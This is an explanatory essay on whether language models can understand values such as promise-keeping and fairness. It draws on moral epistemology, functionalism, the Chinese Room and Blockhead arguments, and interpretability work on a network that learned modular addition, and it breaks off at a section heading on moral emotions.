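# Whether an AI Can Understand Values by Non-Human Means, and How to Tell

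## What it is to understand a value

A value, such as honesty, fairness, loyalty or the avoidance of suffering, is something that counts for or against an action, a person or a state of affairs. People come to grasp values through feeling, upbringing and life with others. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is exposed to them through text. Engineers train it to predict enormous amounts of writing and then train it further to act as an assistant. Such models now discuss moral dilemmas fluently. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a system trained this way can understand a value or only imitate people who do. Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which covers several different achievements.

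One case is enough to distinguish them. Suppose you promised a friend that you would burn her letters unread after her death. She has died, and her son asks you for the letters.

The simplest response to this case is to name what is at stake: a promise, loyalty to the dead, privacy, and the claim of a grieving son. A keyword search would find most of these. Giving the usual verdict takes slightly more. Most people would probably tell you to keep your word, but someone could give that answer just by remembering that decent people keep promises to the dying, without knowing what such promises are for.

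Understanding begins with knowing why the promise counts. Your friend left the letters intact when she died because she was relying on you to burn them, and she can no longer release you. Someone who understands this can also tell what would change the answer. If she told you in her last week that she had changed her mind, the promise no longer binds you, because she was entitled to cancel it. If the letters name a hereditary illness that her son's doctors need to know about, the promise still counts but is outweighed, and you might let a doctor read the relevant page and burn the rest. It makes no difference whether the son asks politely or whether the letters are in a shoebox or a safe.

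Understanding a value is different from caring about it. Someone who had promised to burn a friend's letters could understand what the promise meant and still sell them to a biographer. Another person could care a great deal but understand little, and burn the letters out of devotion even after the friend had changed her mind. Understanding and caring are also both distinct from phenomenal consciousness, which in this case would mean having a subjective experience of feeling bound by the promise.

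Understanding a value and caring about it are harder to separate than the biographer example suggests. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a drug that many people desperately need and then raise its price. He can explain perfectly well that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the drug. But he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason against doing it, and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money. Dishaw contrasts him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price and then raises it anyway. The weak-willed manager fails only in motivation, but Dishaw thinks the first manager also fails to understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what to do. A critic can reply that the first manager is an ordinary amoralist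 who understands morality perfectly but doesn't care about it. Still, the contrast offers a workable way to separate understanding from motivation, by treating reaching the right conclusion about what to do as part of understanding and acting on it as part of motivation.

### Explaining why, or knowing it

For an exact statement of what understanding a moral matter involves, the usual starting point is a list of abilities that Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, sets out. Take the claim that it would be wrong to give the son the letters, and take the promise as the reason. To understand why the claim is true, you must believe it, believe that the promise is why, and be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things:

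1. Follow an explanation that someone else gives. Your sister says that your friend kept the letters only because she trusted you to destroy them, and you can see how that bears on the son's request.
2. Explain it in your own words. You can tell the son why you are refusing without reciting "a promise is a promise".
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. Knowing only that you promised and that your friend never released you, you conclude that you should not hand the letters over, or probably should not.
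4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. A colleague asked you to delete his voice diary when he died, and you nodded. Nobody used the word "promise", and you still conclude that his daughter should probably not have it.
5. Supply the reason from the conclusion. If someone tells you only that handing over the letters would be wrong, you point to the promise and not to the risk that the son will lose them.
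6. Supply the reason in a similar case. If someone tells you that the mother's doctor should not repeat to the son what she said in the consulting room, you point to medical confidence, since nobody there promised to burn anything.

The abilities that involve similar cases matter most, because a person with a good memory and one much-discussed example could manage the others. Hills uses the same point to separate understanding from knowledge. You can know why something is wrong because a reliable person told you, and still be unable to judge a similar case when the details change. She compares understanding to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice and can seldom pass on by telling.

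On her account, nobody can understand why something is right if it isn't right, so a person who reaches the wrong verdict gets no credit for understanding why. This is awkward in hard cases. Dishaw's example is Anna, a journalist about to leave for a conflict zone, who decides to lie to her family to spare them sleepless nights. Dishaw stipulates that she should have told the truth. Yet Anna counted the dishonesty as a reason against lying and her family's fear as a reason for it. Both are real reasons, and she only weighed them badly, so it seems harsh to say that she understood nothing. Likewise, someone who agonises over the letters and wrongly gives the son one of them may understand more than someone who burns them all by rote, but a test that marks only verdicts would rank the second person higher.

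Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects Hills's account more fundamentally. Sliwa argues that understanding why an act is wrong is simply knowing enough about why it is wrong, a position close to the one Riaz (2014) defended in *Moral understanding and knowledge*. In Hills's example, Mary, who has thought about vegetarianism for years, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, but has nothing to say about fish or about animals kept in better conditions. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why. Sliwa replies that Eleanor just knows less. Mary can distinguish many ways in which farming might be cruel (crowded stalls, young taken from their mothers, terror on the way to slaughter) and knows which of them actually occur. Eleanor has only a vague idea of how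 farming might be cruel.

Eleanor might try to catch up by listening to others, but the philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, thinks that accepting statements, however many, does not amount to a grasp: a student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's word and still not see why the theorem follows. Sliwa replies that someone can accept a sentence and learn little from it. Suppose two people hear a doctor say that a friend died of "small cell carcinoma". The one with medical training rules out other lung cancers, while the other rules out car crashes and heart attacks. They learn different things from the same words because a listener can exclude only the possibilities she can already tell apart. With weeks of conversation, Eleanor might come to understand. Grimm's worry partly remains, since it is hard to say how much knowledge is enough without mentioning the connections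 that Hills's abilities are meant to capture. But Sliwa has shown that learning from others' words is a matter of degree and depends heavily on what the listener can already distinguish.

Sliwa also thinks Hills requires too much verbal explanation. In one of Sliwa's examples, Julie is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right. When asked why, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to. Sliwa credits her with deep moral understanding. On this view, the capacity to understand is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, which different people may have through perception, imagination, emotional response, or reasoning. Someone with weak emotional responses can compensate by reasoning, and vice versa. This leaves limited room for unfamiliar kinds of mind, since Sliwa is writing about people and adds that some of what makes an act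 wrong, such as the shame of a person who has survived an assault, may be fully accessible only to those who have been through something similar.

Julie's case shows the difference between Hills and Sliwa that matters most for testing a language model. A model that could not explain itself would fail on Hills's view but might not on Sliwa's, which treats a good explanation as good evidence of understanding but not as part of it. Language models are mostly the reverse of Julie. They explain readily, so the main concern is how much their explanations count as evidence that they understand.

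### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful framework for asking whether machines understand. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and holds that both must be specified. "Do language models understand morality?" is therefore too loose to answer, and a better question is "Does this trained model, with no outside help, understand why promises to the dead are binding?", which specifies both the system and what it is supposed to understand.

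Chen and colleagues then sort existing views into two families. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having internal representations or procedures that match the structure of the target. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. Hills's view belongs to the ability-based family. Chen and colleagues place views of understanding as knowledge in the model-based family, but they caution that knowledge usually requires belief and that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs.

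Their example compares two very simple machines that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of distances measured for falls of one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%. LOOK-UP scores higher because its entries come from real falls, which include air resistance, while the formula ignores it.

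Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about which machine understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the score only as evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. More data from the same test cannot settle their disagreement, but a different test might help. Asked about a fall of 2.37 seconds, EQUATION returns roughly 27.5 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. So someone who defines understanding as an ability can also favour EQUATION, provided that the ability includes handling new cases. John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses from stored answers raise the same worry about retrieval on a larger scale.

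For a moral version, imagine a table of ten thousand dilemmas, each with the verdict most people give, and a program that works from reasons: promises bind, the person who received a promise can cancel it, and grave harm to others can outweigh it. On familiar dilemmas, the table may well match people's verdicts more often, since the program's principles are idealised, like a frictionless fall in physics. *Idealization in moral understanding* draws a comparison of this kind between moral understanding and science. Now suppose the son turns out to need the letters for a diagnosis. If the table has no entry for this case, the nearest match is "keep the promise". The program can at least count the son's need as a reason against keeping it.

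Both kinds of account have problems. For accounts based on internal properties, it is hard to say which properties matter, and a system might contain the right representation without using it. We would hesitate to say that a man understands gravitation if he constantly misapplies Newton's law, even if a scan showed the law represented in his brain. Ability-based accounts rely on tests, and because every test is finite, someone has to judge how general an ability the results support. That is one reason researchers who start from behaviour end up examining a system's internals too.

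Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that a philosopher might add to either account, history and experience. To illustrate the first, suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions, and that sessions with a different but similar Alex would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who feels that the therapist understands only the Alex it met thinks history matters. The second requirement is behind a mother's remark to her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows what the word means. How far either requirement applies to values is disputed. The answer matters a great deal for language models, because their history is strange and nobody knows how to measure their experience, if they have any.

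### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish a system's performance, which is what it does on a test, from its competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A child who understands promises may fail a question about the letters because it contains the word "executor", while a student may pass because the same question came up last year. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with applying the distinction to contests between people and machines, where scores may differ because the testers gave the task differently. Chen and colleagues add that a measure loses its value as evidence once developers optimise a system for it.

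We can usually infer people's competence from their performance, because we know a good deal about how people come to pass tests. A law student who does well on the bar exam has nearly always read cases and argued about them. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top tenth on the same exam, but Chen and colleagues point out that its score reflects no legal experience and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam picks out in humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that good answers in moral scenarios do not establish that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. The model may still have that understanding.

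*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them "based on morally relevant considerations". The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, uses the allocation of organ transplants to show why the difference matters. A hospital would want to know why a model had agreed with doctors in past cases, as well as how often. If the model relied on a feature that tends to accompany medical need, it will disagree with doctors about some patient who has one but not the other, and no one can say in advance which patient.

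This definition of competence is close to what understanding meant in the letters case. It also lets us define imitation clearly, as producing the outputs of someone who understands, but by means that do not track the reasons. The definition does not require the means of competence to be human.

### A child's route and a language model's

Children start on the way to understanding a value before they can talk. Newborns often cry when they hear another newborn cry. During the second year, many toddlers begin to pat or hug a person in distress, or fetch a toy, sometimes one that would comfort the toddler rather than the other person. So children respond to some of what makes hurting people bad well before they have any concept of wrong.

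Next, adults correct children, and how they do it depends on the kind of rule broken. When a child hits, adults tend to point to the victim and say, "Look, she's crying." When a child eats with her fingers, they talk about what we do and don't do at the table. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others tested whether children pick up the difference by asking questions such as "What if the teacher said it was all right?" By three or four, many children say that hitting would still be wrong, but that breaking a dress code or a seating rule would be fine. Later researchers disputed how sharp the distinction is, particularly across cultures. But the question is clever, because a child who had only memorised a list of forbidden acts would have no basis for answering it.

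Children learn about promises later, building on all this. A child makes some promises, breaks some, and finds out what it is like when a friend gives away a secret. By the time an adult faces the son at the door, they connect "promise" with many such experiences, but also with a lot of hearsay. Few people have ever held a dead friend's letters, and most of what anyone thinks about deathbed promises comes from stories and other people's opinions, much of it through text.

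A language model learns almost entirely from text, at least at first. In the first stage, pretraining, software splits documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then penalizes the model by −log *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *P* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal settings, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

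That procedure makes no reference to right and wrong, but the text is full of people giving reasons, accusing, apologising and making excuses. Suppose a man in a novel swore to burn some letters but then opens one. Keeping track of the oath helps the network predict what happens next. Having learned that the word "swore" tends to precede trouble may also help, and the penalty for a given prediction is the same whichever of these the network used.

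Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the model towards replies that the second network scores highly. In another, developers write down principles and a model judges replies against them, replacing some of the human ratings. Both methods resemble correcting a child, in that approval follows some acts and not others. But they reward the reply. A rater may prefer an answer about the letters for its reasoning or for its gentle tone, and the score does not record which.

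The penalty and the score leave this open, so researchers also look at what happens between input and output. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each list. Each layer updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for "letters" can carry information about a promise several sentences back. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations. They can also add numbers to the activations to see how the output changes, which is called steering. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that detected broad moral categories in activations, most clearly in the middle layers, and takes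 this to suggest that learning from text can produce moral abstractions that nobody explicitly taught. It also cites work on models whose concrete judgements do not fit the general principles they endorse, so detecting a moral category in a model is not enough to show that the model has Hills's six abilities.

Chen and colleagues report an argument from the philosophy of language that a route through text may be the right kind of history. When you say "Napoleon", you refer to Napoleon because you belong to a chain of speakers that leads back to him, and a model trained on those speakers' writing may belong to it too. If so, the same might hold for "betrayal", since many of the people who wrote about betrayal had suffered it. Critics answer that the connection has to run through a body with senses, or through an intention to communicate. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the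 model's word refers to betrayal, just as Eleanor's word "cruel" already referred to cruelty.

Eleanor's case illustrates the difficulty fairly well. A pretrained model gets everything it has from other people's testimony, and Hills doubts that testimony can pass on understanding. But Hills recommends practice instead, and pretraining is a kind of practice, in which the network repeatedly receives the first half of somebody's reasoning and has to produce the next word. It is practice at predicting what people write, though, and people write moral verdicts out of habit and conformity as well as for reasons. Pretraining could build something like Hills's abilities where the reasons are the best guide to the next word, but a very large LOOK-UP where simpler cues work as well. A model with those abilities and a LOOK-UP would probably give the same verdict about the letters, since many novels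 contain deathbed promises. They would be more likely to differ about a friend who asked you to erase a recording of her voice, and whose son wants it so that a company can use it to generate new speech.

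## The argument that different machinery can do the same job

A language model learns a word like "promise" differently from a child, and it is made of different parts. Philosophers were arguing about whether such differences matter to having a mind long before language models existed. Most of those who think they need not matter are functionalists. According to functionalism, a state counts as hunger or a belief because of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other states, and the material it is made of is secondary.

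### Hunger in an octopus

Functionalism owes much of its popularity to a short argument that Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, aimed at the theory that every mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. If hunger is a particular physical-chemical state of the brain, every hungry creature must be in that state.
2. People and octopuses both get hungry.
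3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger differs between people and octopuses.
4. So hunger is not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

The third premise is an empirical claim about biology. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable, but he admitted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice. The eyes of octopuses and mammals are nearly identical, although they evolved from different kinds of cells. He argued that the brain-state theory requires this kind of match for every mental state, so a single exception would refute it.

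Putnam's alternative starts from how we recognise these states. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it looked for water and stopped looking once it had drunk. So any animal we call thirsty already seems to have a certain rough organisation, whatever its brain is made of. For pain, he suggested that a creature needs preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals rank very low among its preferences. He didn't list neurons as a requirement. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for the general idea that different physical or computational mechanisms can produce the same mental capacity.

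Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made a similar case about science in general, using Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The law covers monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but the exchanges have no interesting physical property in common, and an economist loses nothing by ignoring the physics. Fodor suspected that psychology relates to neurology as economics relates to physics. He added that computers might one day fit psychological descriptions without having neurons.

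Promises, like money, take many physical forms, since people make them by speaking, signing or nodding. But this doesn't show that understanding a promise can also take many physical forms. On that question, Putnam's and Fodor's arguments support only the weaker claim that a lack of neurons is not, by itself, a reason to say that a system understands nothing. They leave open whether any particular system has the right organisation.

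### Are real cases rare?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that neuroscientists work as if multiple realisation were false. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human brain in the early twentieth century, drew on 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers worked out much of human vision by studying macaque monkeys. Such comparisons between species would be a poor method if each species' brain did the same job in its own way.

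Bechtel and Mundale also explain that the octopus example seemed convincing because philosophers describe minds and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal seek food, but describe brains finely, so they find one mental state and many brain states. Octopus hunger differs from human hunger in what the animal seeks and how it seeks it. If we describe the mind and the brain at the same level of detail, most of the mismatch goes away.

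In *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, Aizawa (2009) disputes that brain mapping undermines multiple realisation. But even if Bechtel and Mundale are right about brains, their conclusion covers only living things, and most of their evidence comes from mammals, which inherited a common plan. Language models did not inherit this plan, so the success of macaque research provides little evidence about them either way.

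In *The Multiple Realization Book*, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter standard, which they illustrate with corkscrews. Two waiter's corkscrews with different coloured handles are not two ways of realising a corkscrew, because colour doesn't affect how a corkscrew works. Handle length does, but slightly different lengths don't count either, because they are ordinary variation among corkscrews of one type. For a genuine case, one classification must group two things together and another must separate them. The features that separate them must also be among those that make them members of the shared group, and the difference must go beyond the variation within that group. A waiter's corkscrew and one that lifts the cork with a pair of winged levers have a much better claim to be two ways of realising a corkscrew.

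By this standard, Polger and Shapiro find the evidence for multiply realised minds weak, including the evidence from artificial intelligence. They also give little weight to imaginary cases. *Evidence and Modality* revisits a line from their book about the android in *Star Trek*, "stories about Commander Data are not data". The complaint is fair, because the debate relied so heavily on imagined Martians and robots. A real network whose workings researchers have worked out in detail is better evidence, and at least one now exists.

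### How coarse should the description be?

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* names two ways to go wrong in judging what has a mind. A theory is liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them.

Coarse descriptions tend to be too liberal, attributing minds to things that lack them. If having a mind meant only registering one's surroundings and acting to keep them a certain way, a thermostat would have one. Block considers a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two internal states connected in just this way, and it would feel no pain. Adding detail to the description doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Block imagines a very rich man who rigs the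 economy of Bolivia so that its credits, debits and growth rates stand in the same relations as his own mental states. Block takes it as given that the economy would still not have a mind.

Detailed functional descriptions make the opposite error by excluding creatures that seem to think. Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and publish in our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians learn abilities that are innate in us, and that their brains reduce computation where ours reduce memory use. A theory that reserves thought for creatures with human psychology would imply that the Martians have never had a thought. Block doubts that any version of functionalism can avoid both errors.

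Whether a machine can understand fairness depends on what "understanding fairness" means. For example, three friends agree to pick apples and share them, but one falls ill after an hour and goes home. If understanding fairness here only means detecting unequal shares, a spreadsheet can do it. But no machine could qualify, however it behaved, if understanding also requires the brain activity and memories of childhood quarrels over sharing that people bring to the question.

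A useful description lies somewhere between these. It would list the considerations that bear on each friend's share, such as who did the work, who needs the apples and what the friends agreed, and specify how they interact. A system that fits the description gives the ill friend more after learning that she had lent the ladders and the van, but doesn't change her share after learning her name. It also responds to the same considerations in a dispute over who deserves credit for a film script. The description leaves open whether the system uses neurons or lists of numbers to do this.

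Block would object that this description uses words like "agreed" and "needs", when functionalists promised to define the mind without mental vocabulary. That is a serious problem for a definition of mind. Finding out whether a system understands fairness is a smaller task, because we can take agreements and needs for granted.

As Bechtel and Mundale remark, the right grain depends on why you are comparing things. Anyone who plans to rely on a system's judgement in new cases needs roughly this middle grain, because two systems that differ at this level will eventually disagree about somebody's share. A psychologist studying why children protest at small slices needs a finer one. Critics who think fairness has to be felt will say the middle grain omits the essential part. They may be right, but they need to argue for it, since a finer description is not automatically better.

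### The Chinese Room and Blockhead

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined that he was in a room with a rulebook written in English and that he knew no Chinese. People push notes in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and pushes the result back. The people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of it. He argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks in the room, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his view, understanding requires grasping what symbols mean, and a program can never achieve that by handling symbols according to their shape.

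The example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding the symbols in it. The usual answer, called the systems reply, is that this is unsurprising because Searle only plays the part of the processor. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still not understand a word. Defenders answer that his head would then hold two systems with different stores of information. If he were asked in English whether the apples were shared fairly, he would draw on his own opinions, but if he were asked in Chinese, the rules might produce the opposite view. The disagreement then depends mostly on intuitions about a rulebook too large for anyone to picture. Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more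 symbols, which leads to the separate question of whether words learned from text have meaning.

The Chinese Room argument is little help in judging particular systems, because if it works, it works against every program. It therefore doesn't distinguish between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two machines that predict falls. Searle allowed that materials other than brain tissue might have whatever causal powers brains have, and denied only that running a program could be enough for understanding.

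Ned Block's other famous machine, which philosophers have nicknamed Blockhead, is more useful. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses it against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone might type, a view he develops from Alan Turing's test. Suppose programmers list every possible hour of typed conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. When you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches yours so far and prints the next line. It can talk for an hour about the apples, or about anything else, only by searching the list.

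Nobody could build Block's machine, which answers from a stored list of conversations. There are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ ways to fill a thousand characters from a set of thirty symbols, and the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. Other critics think the machine's behaviour would still show that it isn't intelligent, since its stored conversations last only an hour. The programmers could store longer conversations, but any finite list would eventually run out.

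If the Blockhead example works, it shows that internal organisation matters, because two systems can give equally good answers while only one deserves credit for intelligence. It doesn't show that the organisation must be human, and Block was careful not to claim that. He compares intelligent Martians and humans to two solutions to one engineering problem, such as a program that draws inferences directly from English sentences and another that first translates them into logical notation. Blockhead is a problem for people who judge intelligence by answers alone, but functionalists can accept all of this because their theory was always about internal states as well as outputs.

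The list is too large for any real system to store, so a language model that copes with long, unfamiliar conversations must be generalising somehow. It could still be generalising from the wrong features.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest real example of a non-human method comes from a very small network. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design behind language models, to do clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 50 + 100 = 37. A person would add the numbers to get 150 and then subtract 113. The network instead represents the numbers as rotations and combines them, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

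The method relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

The network places each number on a circle. In one of its arrangements, each step from a number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn. Leaving out complete turns, 50 sits at 70.1° and 100 at 140.2°. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for the first angle, and −0.768 and 0.640 for the second. The identities then give

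cos(*x* + *y*) = (0.341 × −0.768) − (0.940 × 0.640) ≈ −0.86

sin(*x* + *y*) = (0.940 × −0.768) + (0.341 × 0.640) ≈ −0.50

These are the coordinates of the point at 210.3°, the position of 37. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between that point and the candidate's position. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, and 38 scores 0.71. But 45 is almost at the same position as 37 and scores 0.998, which is too close to separate the two reliably. So the network uses five arrangements at once, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of a turn, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 37 would total 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

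Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance without the five key frequencies but improved slightly without the other 95%.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. The circular method had already been developing for some time. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a constant pressure on the network's weights to shrink, removed the memorised answers. Without some such pressure, the network never improved in this way. So the same network went from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION while its score on the training sums stayed at 100%.

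This seems to meet Polger and Shapiro's standard. The network and a pupil with a pencil both add on a 113-hour clock, but the methods that produce their answers differ, and by far more than two pupils' methods would. However, this case concerns arithmetic, while Polger and Shapiro's doubts concern states like pain and belief. Machines can also do this addition in more than one way. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks that learned to add without these identities. Those networks had no attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information across tokens.

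### From sums to shares

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this method is specific to modular addition, so the method itself doesn't carry over to values. A broader lesson might, which is that a strange method can be correct and general, and that people can find this out by examining it.

The largest obstacle is finding right answers to test against. Each of the 12,769 sums has a provably right answer, but for fairness, testers usually have to rely on what most people say. A network that perfectly predicts people's verdicts on new cases has learned the structure of those verdicts. If it were trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society, it could generalise flawlessly and still be wrong about slavery.

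Testers have a partial answer key for questions about values. A promise no longer binds once its recipient cancels it, and swapping two friends' names shouldn't change their shares. A consideration that counts in one case should also count in a similar one, unless something explains the difference. Testers can check whether an AI's answers fit these rules without deciding how much need should weigh against work, so they can catch much imitation even when they can't confirm that the final judgment is right.

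An understanding of values may also have no structure as neat as a circle. The network dropped its memorised answers because a compact general method existed and training favoured it. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, doubt that any set of principles captures what makes acts right or wrong. If they are correct, judging fairness well is more like trained perception than applying a formula, and researchers looking inside a network would have no formula to recognise.

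It would be generous to say that the small network understands addition. It cannot explain a sum or produce the fact that 50 + 100 is 150 in ordinary arithmetic, and it does nothing further with its answers. But it adds well by a method unlike ours, which is enough to refute the idea that only human methods are general. Understanding why a promise is binding takes a wider set of abilities than the network has.

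### Judging an unfamiliar method

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of treating any departure from the human method as a lack of real ability. In their view, a system with a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition, however odd the algorithm looks to us. They answer the objection that humans are our only clear example of thinking in language by saying that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but shouldn't be part of the definition of what we are looking for.

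Millière and Rathkopf also describe three causes that can make a language model's performance understate its competence. The first is an extra demand in the test. In an experiment they discuss, Hu and Frank gave models pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking the models which sentence was better English often gave worse results than checking which one they assigned a higher probability. The second cause is too little computation. A model may fail if it must answer at once but succeed if it can work through the steps first. The third is interference between mechanisms. Nanda's network had already formed its circular method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums.

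All of these could affect a moral test. A model might weigh the apple-pickers' claims sensibly and then get the division into kilos wrong. But someone could excuse any failure this way, so the defence needs independent evidence that the obstacle lies outside the ability being tested. People may not agree on what understanding values includes. Hills holds that it includes being able to explain a verdict, but if Sliwa is right that someone can understand without being able to explain, asking for an explanation tests an additional ability.

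In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) take an opposing view. They argue that tests should check whether a model matches people under human-like constraints, such as limited memory and learning from each result as it comes in. They criticise Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments and proposed as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

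One paper tests Centaur on a game in which players choose a rocket, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then choose an alien who may hand over treasure. The paper derives four requirements from theories of how people play: updating estimates after each result, planning with the odds of reaching each planet, holding information in memory until the reward arrives, and using a memory that holds only three or four items and fades. Centaur meets only the third, which carries a sixth of the weight, so it scores 0.17 for structure but 0.96 for matching human performance.

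Da Pelo and colleagues also try to show that the behavioural match is easy to achieve. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 60% to the choices people made, and the best of several ordinary language models assigned about 58%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary models had been given each trial's rewards. Without that information, the best model dropped to about 51%, barely better than a coin toss. But their main point, that matching behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism, doesn't depend on the experiment, since the Blockhead example already supports it.

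Under the fourth requirement, Centaur loses marks because its memory is too good. A memory better than a human's makes it a worse model of how people play the game, but not a worse player. Similarly, the aeroplane, which Da Pelo and colleagues mention, can fly even though its mechanisms are too unlike a bird's to explain how birds fly. Their requirement is reasonable as a standard for explaining human minds. If it were used to decide whether something has a capacity at all, it would count against a judge of fairness who never forgot a piece of evidence.

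At times they do seem to want the stronger standard. They deny that current systems are "cognitive" in a structural sense, but only because such systems don't explain how people reason and plan, which returns to the aeroplane comparison. At the end of the paper they sketch a more promising idea, a "minimal cognitive core" that apes could have as well as people: integrated perception, flexible inference, and action whose results feed back into perception. This is a proposal about what it takes to have a mind, and it isn't chauvinist in Block's sense merely because a text-only model would fail it. But it needs its own defence, particularly for values. A judge who becomes completely paralysed keeps her grasp of fairness, but she acquired it during years of acting among other people, so her case can't show whether something that never had such a life could acquire it.

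## The argument that a value must be felt or shared to be grasped

Every being that has clearly understood fairness or cruelty so far has also had feelings and lived among others. Sentimentalists, whose best-known forerunner is the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, explain this by saying that emotions such as guilt, sympathy and indignation are part of grasping a value. Cognitivists about moral understanding think that grasping a value means reasoning well with the right concepts, and that feelings help people do this but aren't essential.

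Suppose a teacher makes a boy with a stammer read aloud, and smiles while the class laughs. A cognitivist thinks someone who felt nothing about this could still understand why it was cruel. A sentimentalist thinks that person would be missing something, even if they could list everything wrong with what the teacher did.

### Moral emotions and moral zombies

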